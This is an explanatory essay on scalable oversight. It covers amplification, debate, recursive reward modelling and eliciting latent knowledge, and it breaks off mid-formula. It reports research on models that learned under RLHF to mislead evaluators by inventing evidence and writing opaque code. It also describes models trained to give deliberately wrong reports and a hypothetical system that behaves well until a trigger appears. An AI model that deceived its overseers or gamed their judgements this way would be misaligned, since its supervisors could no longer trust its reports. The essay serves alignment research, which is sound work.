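# Whether amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling can elicit knowledge that AI systems have but humans cannot verify

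## What it means for an AI system to know something people cannot check

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided, by giving the human supervisor help from other AI systems. In amplification, AI assistants answer the parts of a hard question and a person combines their answers. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. In recursive reward modelling, people grade a system's work with help from systems they trained earlier on easier grading tasks. Researchers proposed all three between 2016 and 2018 as approaches to scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of that term from the literature: making good use of limited human oversight, and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.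 According to the same paper, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Proponents hoped these methods would help supervisors learn from AI systems as well as grade them accurately. A system trained on a great deal of data may pick up facts that no person knows, and a supervisor with good enough help might be able to draw them out. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how the system gets its information and partly on what it means to say that it knows something.

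### Learning from data

In a hypothetical example, a road agency wants early warning of bridge failures. It has records of a million bridges, covering each bridge's design, materials, traffic and sensor readings, and whether it failed within ten years. Its engineers train a neural network on these records rather than writing rules for predicting failure themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units, with a number, or weight, for the strength of each connection. The network takes in one bridge's record and outputs a probability that the bridge will fail.

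At first the weights are random and the output is useless. Training then repeats one step a very large number of times. The computer compares the network's outputs with what happened to the bridges and sums up the error in a single number, the loss. It works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

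θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent.

The formula has no terms for steel or concrete. Training keeps a change to the weights if it lowers the error, whether or not a person could describe the change. The patterns the network learns to detect, called its features, therefore come from training rather than from a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in an image model, early layers may detect edges and later layers faces. Some of the bridge network's features might likewise match ideas that engineers already have, such as a corroded cable, while others might match nothing that engineers have a word for.

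### When people supply the grade

People can eventually check the bridge network's predictions against what happens, which they can't do for many AI systems. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, similarly start by learning to predict text. But developers also want them to give good advice and sound analysis. No archive records which advice was good, so developers ask people to judge it.

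The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices through this formula:

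P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Once the reward model predicts the raters well, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly on it. The reward model stands in for the raters because people could not grade the enormous number of answers that training produces. (For mathematics and code, developers can often skip the raters and let a program check the answers.)

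Raters are the only source of information about truth in this process. If they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, neither the reward model nor the language model gets any signal about the difference. A good deal of evidence shows that raters often cannot. Studies collected in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) found that people take fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that they tend to prefer longer and better-formatted answers whatever the content. Raters without specialist training do worst on tasks that need it, such as analysing a geopolitical crisis or judging whether health advice is clinically appropriate (*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). Even when checking summaries of a passage, which needs no special training, evaluators in one experiment missed more than half of the critical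 errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which cites that experiment, classes the difficulty as fundamental, because a reward model learns what people approve of and a system in training can exploit any gap between approval and quality.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured that gap. It compared language models before and after training on rewards that imitated human judgement, using two tasks, answering a two-choice question about a long passage and writing a program to a specification. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, their approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading task (under two different reward models) and by 14.3 points on programming, but the models' correctness barely rose. The evaluators'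 error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs and, in one version of the reading task, from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models had learned, for example, to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write less readable programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

The models were small, with about seven billion weights each, and the time limits were tight. Wen and colleagues could count the errors because people without time limits had settled the reading questions and written thorough tests for the programs. So the experiment concerns raters who were short of time. The same training could go wrong in the same way on a question that nobody could settle even with unlimited time, but nobody would be able to measure the errors. The slides *Iterated Amplification and Debate* describe this as a training signal problem, which arises once the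 behaviour of AI systems is too complex for people to judge or perform.

### Having, reporting, verifying, understanding

Four things are easily confused: a model has a piece of information, the model reports it, people can verify the report, and people can understand why the report is true. Any of the first three can hold without the next.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of the first gap. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers that draws on the model. For a question with a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. With two right phrasings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, and a method that orders five of them correctly gets 5/6. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that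 uses its internal computation ranks answers better than any method that uses only the probabilities it assigns to words in its output.

The researchers tested this on three openly available models with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who is married to whom. The internal method was a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that read the model's internal state and predicted whether an answer was correct. On average it found 40% more knowledge than the external methods, with a range of 14% to 57% across the three models. For 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

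Researchers can also deliberately train a model to give reports that differ from the information it has. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually still recover what a model knew, regardless of its output. Such information, which a model uses for its task but does not report by default, is called latent knowledge.

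If a model does report something, people need a procedure to verify it that would give a different result if the report were false. They can redo a calculation or run an experiment. They can also wait to see whether the report was right, which works for weather forecasts but is dangerous when the report is about whether a bridge can safely carry traffic.

People can verify a claim without understanding why it is true, and formal proofs in mathematics are the clearest example. A formal proof is a list of statements in an artificial language, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A short program can check every step, so someone who trusts the program can accept the theorem without following the argument, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. They still need to read the theorem to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, and they may have no idea why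 it holds. For some purposes, they don't need to know why. A verified warning is enough to justify closing a bridge, but engineers need to know what is wrong with the bridge to repair it.

### Saying that a model knows

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of knowledge, but none has become standard for AI systems. The ranking measure of Gekhman and colleagues works only where researchers already have the right answers, which they need to train the classifier and to score it. Researchers therefore need a looser criterion for facts that people cannot check.

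*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the fullest attempt to explain what it means for an AI system to know something people cannot check. The report, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is about how to train a model to tell people what it knows. Its main example is an AI-run vault whose cameras can show a diamond that is no longer there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu state that they have no formal definition of knowledge and that human judgement is the final arbiter. They can work without a definition because they look for clear failures. To show that a training method fails, a critic must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The last condition is most plausible when a model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event takes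 place.

The bridge network can supply such a case. Suppose the agency extends it to predict each bridge's sensor readings year by year and to answer questions in words. For one bridge it correctly predicts that every sensor on the main span will go dead in the sixth year. Asked whether the span will still be standing in the seventh, it answers yes. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would strongly suggest that it knew better. Put in terms of the bridge, they are:

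1. The question is plainly about something in the world, and its meaning is clear both here and in the training examples. A collapse qualifies, where a hairline crack might not.
2. The answer given and the better answer are very different.
3. A collapse has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model has mastered the way people talk about bridges standing and falling, including in hypothetical cases, and answers correctly when people could work out the answer themselves.
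5. The fate of the span matters to the training loss, so that the best predictions would be different if the span were going to stand.
6. Something in the model's computation reliably tracks whether spans collapse, and the model's loss is lower because of it.
7. For this bridge in particular, that same part of the computation makes the predictions fit a world in which the span falls much better than one in which it stands.

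None of these seven features is necessary for a model to know something. Together they are not quite sufficient either, since Christiano and colleagues allow that someone might construct a case in which a model has all seven but intuitively does not know. They also say they have no way to test whether an arbitrary model has these features. The sixth and seventh are the most demanding because they concern what happens inside the network, and even when a network predicts well, its weights are not labelled with what they represent.

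These criteria require only that people can understand the question and what a collapse looks like, even if they can't follow the model's reasons. Under them, a model can know that a bridge will fail even if no engineer could ever understand why.

### Three reasons a bridge might fail

Suppose the network honestly answers that the bridge will fail, but the agency's engineers have inspected it and found nothing wrong. The engineers could be in at least three different situations.

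In one case, the designers made an arithmetic error on page 400 of the design, and nobody has noticed because the document is long. If it has 600 pages with thirty calculations on each, and carefully checking one calculation takes five minutes, a full check takes 1,500 hours. No one person would have the patience for that, but an ordinary engineer could do any of the individual checks. The agency can divide the pages among many people, or the model can point to the line with the error. Someone must then trace the wrong figure through the later calculations to see whether the span ends up too weak, and people can check each step of that too.

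In another case, the arithmetic is correct, but the bridge's steel turns brittle under a particular combination of salt, cold and repeated light loads. No engineer knows of this effect because no one has described it. Dividing up the design document will not reveal the problem, since every page is correct by textbook standards. The engineers could still learn of the effect if a person or an AI system proposed it to them. They could expose samples of the alloy to those conditions in a laboratory and compare them with samples kept warm and dry. This might take a year, but they would then have a verified warning and understand the cause, and could look for other bridges made of the same steel.

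The remaining possibility is that the network has found a pattern across its million bridges that corresponds to no cause anyone can name. The pattern would combine thousands of readings, none of which matters much alone. The only support for the warning would then be the network's record. Perhaps it has given a similar warning about 1,000 other bridges and 950 of them failed. An agency would be reckless to ignore that record, but it is evidence about the network, and it applies to this bridge only so far as this bridge resembles the others. Engineers could not check the warning by redoing a step or running an experiment. Christiano and colleagues imagine biology ending up in this position, with large networks that predict living systems well and people who understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

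The last two situations are not permanently distinct, since a pattern that looks like mere correlation today may lead someone to a testable cause next year. The engineers cannot tell from the warning which situation they are in, because the model outputs the same sentence in all three. A model that had simply learned that raters approve of caution would also output that sentence.

Whether AI help can bring out what AI systems know therefore depends on the kind of knowledge. Splitting up a task looks well suited to finding the slip on page 400, and an assistant that can explain and propose experiments might deal with the steel. The pattern is harder, because there may be nothing for an assistant to explain or a debater to point to. Which of these three kinds of knowledge can amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling reach, and how many resources would that take compared with training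 the network in the first place?

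## Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, 2016 to 2018

Paul Christiano set out the ideas behind amplification in online posts in 2016. Papers on debate and amplification from OpenAI, and on recursive reward modelling mainly from DeepMind, followed between May and November 2018. Amplification is the easiest place to start, because the other two methods were explained partly by comparison with it.

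### Splitting, answering, combining and distilling

Christiano began from the difficulty of specifying what a powerful AI system should do. A system that only imitates people will not improve on them, and a system that people reward for actions that look good will not go beyond their judgement. Simple targets also fail. If a road agency told a system only to minimise the chance that a bridge falls down, the system could meet that target by closing every bridge. Christiano therefore proposed capability amplification, a procedure that turns any question-answering system into a somewhat better one and that people could apply repeatedly.

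In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant cannot answer on its own whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and then how much sugar. The assistant answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person did not need to know either figure beforehand to make this comparison, which the assistant could not make itself. This process may be very slow. Christiano allowed the person and the assistant a whole day for a question that the assistant alone would spend a second on.

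A second step, distillation, removes the delay by training a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, joined the two steps into a training loop. They wrote H for the person, X for the current assistant, and Amplify(X) for the person working with several copies of X. One pass through the loop goes like this:

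1. H reads a question Q and writes a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer A to the original question.
4. Gradient descent adjusts X so that it gives the answer A when it sees only Q.

The next pass uses the improved X. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used it to produce the training examples for X.

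At first X answers at random, so H does no better with its help than alone. X learns to copy the easiest of H's answers. H can then rely on X for easy questions and so answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. At each stage, H with copies of X has to be only a little better than X alone. H doesn't have to split questions efficiently, and the copies can work one after another if the task can't be done in parallel. The final X answers in one go, and may use a very different method from the one H used to split the question.

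DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. A search through possible moves improved on the network's first choice, and the network then learned to predict the result of the search. As *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out, the search in Go is a fixed algorithm, whereas in amplification a person directs the improvement. The rules of Go also determine who won, but Christiano and colleagues had no such outside standard. Their method defines a good answer only by how H splits questions and combines the answers, so if H habitually overlooks a consideration, nothing else in the loop will supply it.

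### HCH, and what splitting cannot reach

If distillation worked perfectly, X would answer as the person would alone after one pass. After two, it would answer as the person would with help from people working alone, and after three, those helpers would have helpers too. Christiano called the limit of this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He described it as a person, Hugh, who can consult a machine that answers every question as Hugh would if he had the machine. The result is an endless tree of Hughs, each of whom can hand smaller questions to others.

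In symbols:

HCH = Amplify(HCH)

Giving Hugh access to HCH produces HCH again, so further amplification changes nothing. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training would reach this point only with infinite data, model size and time. HCH is still a useful idealisation because researchers can find out what amplification could achieve at best by asking what an unlimited number of people could achieve if each worked for a short time and saw only a small part of the problem.

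Christiano was unsure how much that was. He gave the example of a textbook on general relativity written by people who each have one day to work and have never studied calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to learn the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread over a great many people, who would somehow have to agree on individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He thought this sounded hard, and that the most interesting obstacle to study was concepts slightly too complicated for any one participant.

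He also defined precisely what it means for amplification to be unable to reach some systems. An obstruction is a division of all the systems that developers could feasibly build into a lower group and an upper group, where amplifying a system from the lower group never produces a system as good as even one in the upper group. Repeating the process does not help, because each round starts and ends in the lower group.

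To show that obstructions can exist, Christiano imagined a person whose brain stores a random function f. Someone reads the person a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and the person replies with a zero or a one. Nobody can work out f except by asking. If each round of amplification lasts one day, or 86,400 seconds, no participant can hear all of a sequence of 86,401 digits. Splitting the sequence doesn't help, because the values of a random function on shorter sequences give no information about its value on a longer one.

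How much this matters depends on what f contains. If it is only random noise, nobody needs it. If it records subtle facts about a person's values, Christiano thought a system could still behave acceptably with a cruder picture of them, such as that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control. The worst case is an f that improves predictions, since a system without it may lose out to one that has it. Hubinger's version of the worry is that if hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, amplification will yield weaker systems than other kinds of training.

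Christiano also considered whether an approximation of HCH would be as capable as the learning algorithm developers use to build it. The approximation cannot be more capable than the algorithm. He didn't know whether it would be as capable, but guessed that it probably would be if the algorithm learned by reinforcement, with a well-advised person grading its output, and probably would not be if it learned purely by predicting what a person would say.

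### The first experiments with amplification

The experiments of 2018 did not test for obstructions, because Christiano and colleagues chose five small mathematical tasks that they already knew how to split. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the person. In one task, the assistant received a permutation of 64 items, which is a rule that assigns each item a different position, and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. The algorithm split the problem by halving, so applying the rule 13 times became applying it six times, then another six, then once more. Only a single application could be looked up directly. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

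The researchers compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. It called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. Learning to split these problems took far fewer examples than learning to solve them, which matters if each example takes up a person's time.

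So the loop can build up from random answers to correct ones without ever seeing the correct answer to a hard question. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split interesting real problems. Their example of such a problem was comparing two designs for a public transport system. People could split it into usefulness, cost and risk, then split cost into construction and maintenance, and so on. Waiting to see which design was better would take about ten years for each data point.

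### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which earlier systems help people grade the next system's output. A reward model learns to predict those grades, so people do not have to produce a good answer for the next system to imitate.

People first train a system, A₁, on a task they can grade unaided. A₁ then helps them grade a second system, A₂, on a harder task, and A₂ helps them grade A₃. At every stage, the helper does a different job from the system being trained. It may summarise a large amount of material, look up background information, work on a sub-problem the person has set, or help interpret the new system's internal workings.

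Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. A person would need many hours to grade each attempt, but could do it much faster with assistants that summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants for them by the same method. In a second example, a system runs experiments and writes a research paper about them, while an assistant reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper reports them accurately.

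The method assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If so, each helper's job can be easier than the job of the system it helps to grade, and people can work upwards from tasks they already know how to judge. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed trip takes almost none.

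Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether a bare yes or no is right is as hard as answering the question. They propose also asking for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. For a question of fact such as "Will the bridge fail?", this remedy depends on there being an explanation to ask for.

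Two further difficulties come from the chain itself. The first is that people have to divide up the evaluation without leaving out anything important. If nobody checks whether the novel plagiarises another book, training does not discourage the system from plagiarising. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose a division while another looks for gaps in it.

Mistakes may also build up from one system to the next. Suppose the first system gives misleading help 2% of the time. If each stage multiplies that rate by 1.5, it reaches about 15% after five more stages. If each stage halves it, it falls to about 0.06%. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether errors would grow or shrink. If the errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, with each system's safety following from that of the one before. They described their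 method as an instance of amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation, and did not claim that it would succeed.

### Debate

Amplification and recursive reward modelling rely on the overseer to find the right questions to ask, with help from the assistants, while in debate an opponent looks for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so a debater gains nothing by helping its opponent mislead the judge. Both debaters can be copies of the same network, which learns by playing against itself. After training, the network can answer questions without holding a debate.

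Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, lying loses and training will favour honesty. They said that experiments were needed to determine whether it is true in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had decided after either of the first two stages could have gone wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. Neither side discusses Bali's beaches or the average temperature in Alaska. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she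 would lose, because she would be admitting that Bob had answered her case for Alaska.

Following a single line of argument saves a lot of work. If a question splits into ten smaller ones, and each of those splits into ten more, down to a depth of six, the resulting tree has 1,000,000 leaves, which are questions small enough to answer directly. Above them are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 questions, each of which someone has to answer by combining ten answers from the level below.

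In HCH, copies of the person answer all 1,111,111 questions. Distillation spares the real person most of this work, because each training example involves only a question and its ten parts. But the answer at the top still depends on what the assistant has learned about all one million leaves. If the assistant is wrong about one leaf in 10,000, the tree contains about 100 wrong leaves. Just one of them could invalidate a proof, though all 100 would hardly affect an average over the whole tree.

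In a debate over the same tree, Alice states her answer to the top question and the ten smaller answers that support it. Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice defends it with ten more answers, and Bob chooses again. After six choices they reach a single leaf, which the judge checks. The judge also has to check at each step that the ten answers support the claim above them. The judge never sees the other 999,999 leaves. The only reason to trust them is that Bob, who wanted to win, did not choose them, which is a good reason if Bob can find a false leaf whenever there is one.

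### What a limited judge can decide

To estimate how hard a question such a game could help a judge answer, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They modelled the human judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. For a question of length 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs one million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far more than any computer can perform.

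Without help, H can settle only the problems in the class called P, which are those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If a single system is allowed to offer a piece of evidence x and H checks it, H can settle the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. A debate with two moves goes further. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and Alice deserves to win if this statement is true:

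∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a move x for Alice such that, for every reply y by Bob, the judge decides the question q in her favour. Each extra move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in board games of limited length and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

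By the theorem, any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters leads to the correct answer. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a statement in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. In the debate, Alice chooses the values after each "there is", Bob chooses those after each "for every", and whichever of them is right has a winning strategy.

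Counting prime numbers shows how it works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. The true counts are four from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of her numbers must be false. If she claims four and three, Bob chooses the upper half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob chooses 12 to 15, and she claims that 13 is prime and that either 14 or 15 is too. Bob chooses 14 and 15, and Alice must name the prime. She says 15, and the judge finds that it is not prime, because it is 3 times 5.

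The judge did a few additions and tested one number. The same debate about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 halvings, although no judge could go through all the numbers. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

The theorem assumes conditions that no developer could arrange. The debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the honest debater must know the true count for every range, even one with more numbers than any computer could examine. The judge never makes a mistake and can be tailored to each problem, whereas a developer has to use the people available. The problem also needs a precise definition, which many questions about the real world do not have. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also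 gave no guarantee that training finds optimal play, and noted that both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again.

Later theorists relaxed some of these assumptions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, kept the all-powerful debaters and asked how little the judge needs to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other names one step as wrong. For a calculation of 2²⁰ (about a million) simple logical operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits. Twenty of them give the location of the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. They proved that for any problem within reach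 of debate, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

So the judge's reading time need not be the main constraint. Optimal play remains the harder condition to meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research system trained by debate would not sabotage its developers' work. The first two of the argument's four main claims are that the system has become good at the debate game and that a system good at the game is mostly honest.

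### The pixel game

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, which was hidden from the judge. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, up to a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them or reveal black background.

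The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters picked each pixel with a search algorithm rather than a trained network. The algorithm tried out 10,000 continuations of the game and could consult the judge's responses, so the experiment approximated very strong play. In the main version, the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel appeared. The researchers averaged the results of three games for each of the nine possible lies, and scored the liar on the lie that worked best for that image. In another version, the liar named no digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

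| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, lie not fixed in advance | Honest debater's win rate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate cut the judge's error rate from about 41% to 11%. About half of that reduction came from making the liar commit to one digit, as did more than two-thirds of the reduction with four pixels. A liar that can change its claim during the game only has to find any wrong digit that fits the pixels already revealed.

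Most of the liar's wins involved persuading the judge that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for instance that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule against revealing background. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black area where an 8 would have ink, but the rule kept the honest debater from showing it, so it lost despite knowing the right answer.

The debaters in the experiment had more information than the judge but no better understanding. The judge already knew what digits look like, and a person who saw the whole image could have read it at once. Irving and colleagues chose this design because few AI systems at the time outperformed people at any suitable task. They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog while revealing only one pixel. In informal play they found it extremely hard to lie, but they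 left proper experiments with human judges to later work.

### Supervising in small pieces

In theory, amplification and debate can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this class can be defined equivalently by polynomial-length games between opponents, which matches debate, or by splitting a problem into parts to polynomial depth, which matches amplification. Leike and colleagues extended the analogy to recursive reward modelling, where one system proposes a piece of work, another responds by helping to evaluate it, and the person judges both.

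The practical difference between debate and amplification is that debate trains an opponent to find the weak point in an answer. To choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, an amplification tree needs ten levels, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A debate needs two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification could gain the same advantage by training an opponent to choose the questions.

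All three methods rest on the claim that a person can supervise a conclusion too large for anyone to grasp by judging only small pieces of the argument for it. In amplification, each piece is a single step of splitting a question or combining answers. In recursive reward modelling, it is an evaluation made with AI assistance, and in debate it is the last point in dispute. The claim holds only if someone can divide the argument into pieces a person can judge, and if correct judgements of the pieces add up to a correct conclusion.

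The arithmetic slip on page 400 of the bridge design meets both conditions. With amplification, the agency could split the review into chapters, pages and lines, and train assistants to take over more and more of it. With recursive reward modelling, it could train assistants to check single calculations and use them to grade a system that reviews whole designs. In a debate, one side would claim that the span is strong enough and the other would point to the faulty line, which an engineer could check in five minutes. The debaters could then argue about whether the wrong figure weakens the span, and narrow that question down to a single calculation too.

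The brittle steel is a harder case because the design document contains no error to find. Someone first has to ask whether salt, cold and repeated light loads could together damage this alloy. In debate, the opponent has a reason to raise the possibility, since doing so might win the debate. The judge would then need some way to settle the matter. Irving and colleagues warned that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A laboratory test would reveal the answer here, but it might take a year, and until then the judge can only compare the two debaters' claims about steel.

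If the network has found a pattern across thousands of readings that matches no cause anyone can name, a debate could still narrow any dispute about the very long calculation behind its output to one multiplication. This would confirm that the network predicts a collapse, but not that the prediction is right, which no single reading can show. Irving and colleagues thought debate could handle many pieces of evidence if they combine by something as simple as addition, with one side stating the total and the other challenging any part of it. They were less sure about evidence that combines in more complicated ways, or about arguments that use concepts the judge can't understand.

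Such a pattern might be what Christiano called an obstruction, and a harmful one because it improves predictions. Whether a large enough tree of people could recover it depends on a property Christiano later called universality. Irving and colleagues were willing to go without some of this knowledge. They suggested that people may not want answers nobody can explain, because systems that give such answers may be less trustworthy. For the road agency, going without this knowledge would mean ignoring warnings that had proved right for 950 of 1,000 bridges.

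## Whether assisted people can know everything a model knows, 2019 to 2020

An overseer with better judgement than an AI system can still miss something the system knows. Suppose a system writes a novel and copies a chapter from an obscure book in its training data. Even an excellent critic may praise the chapter, since nobody can search every book ever printed. Christiano called the task of closing such gaps informed oversight. To judge what a system does, the overseer must know everything relevant that the system knows. Amplification and debate can meet this requirement only if people with enough AI help can learn everything the system knows. In 2019 Christiano tried to define what that would mean, and in 2020 he described the kind of information that seemed most likely to remain inaccessible to them.

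### Informed oversight

The argument for informed oversight is short. Let U(a) be how good an action a really is. The overseer can't observe U, so it rewards the system with its best estimate:

r(a) = E_overseer[U(a)]

Say the system is choosing between two repair plans for a bridge. The overseer expects the first plan to add 30 years to the bridge's life and the second to add 20, so the system learns to choose the first. People who trust the overseer should be happy with that choice if the overseer knows everything the system knows. But the first plan might cover a dangerous crack with fresh concrete, and the system might know this from the sensor readings when the overseer can't tell. Training would then reward the system for a choice it has the information to recognise as bad.

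The argument also assumes that the system keeps choosing whatever would have earned the most reward in training. A system could instead behave well until it sees the factors of a large number that nobody has yet factored, and behave badly from then on. An overseer who knew everything the system knew during training might find no plan to misbehave, because the system had not formed one. Overseers would therefore need both informed oversight and a search for situations in which the system would misbehave.

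### What it means to know more than a model

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out any reasoning that works, or whether some of it is beyond human understanding. He called a question-answering process, A, universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation, C, that it might have to oversee. A could be a debate or HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. C could be the whole process of training the bridge network and running it on a new bridge.

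Comparing what A and C know requires first working out what each believes. This is easy for A, because people can ask it. For C, Christiano allowed any reasonable method. People could take C's answers at face value, or they could treat C as pursuing a goal and infer its beliefs from its actions, as when a chess program's moves imply that it expects Black to win a certain line. They could also look at how C's behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, it is fair to say that the program knows the number is prime.

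These methods can give conflicting results for the same computation. Christiano required A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any of them produces, and did not try to choose between them. The main restriction is that a method must not do the hard work itself. A sign that always reads "unsafe" does not count as knowing that an unsafe bridge is unsafe.

One commenter objected that outputs alone never determine what an imperfect reasoner believes, so people who ascribe beliefs to a program are choosing those beliefs themselves. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding the true beliefs. He also pointed out that adding arbitrary beliefs to C does not make it harder to match. C is hard to match only if its computation makes its beliefs accurate.

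The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. It would be too strict to require A to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. An engineer who learns that a bridge has new bearings will think it less likely to fail, and will be further from the truth if it then falls down. Christiano also had no definition of knowledge or justified belief to work with. He relied on trust instead. Write E₁ for the estimates that A gives, E₂ for those ascribed to C, and E for the estimates of a third party who is comparing them. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of estimates:

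E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

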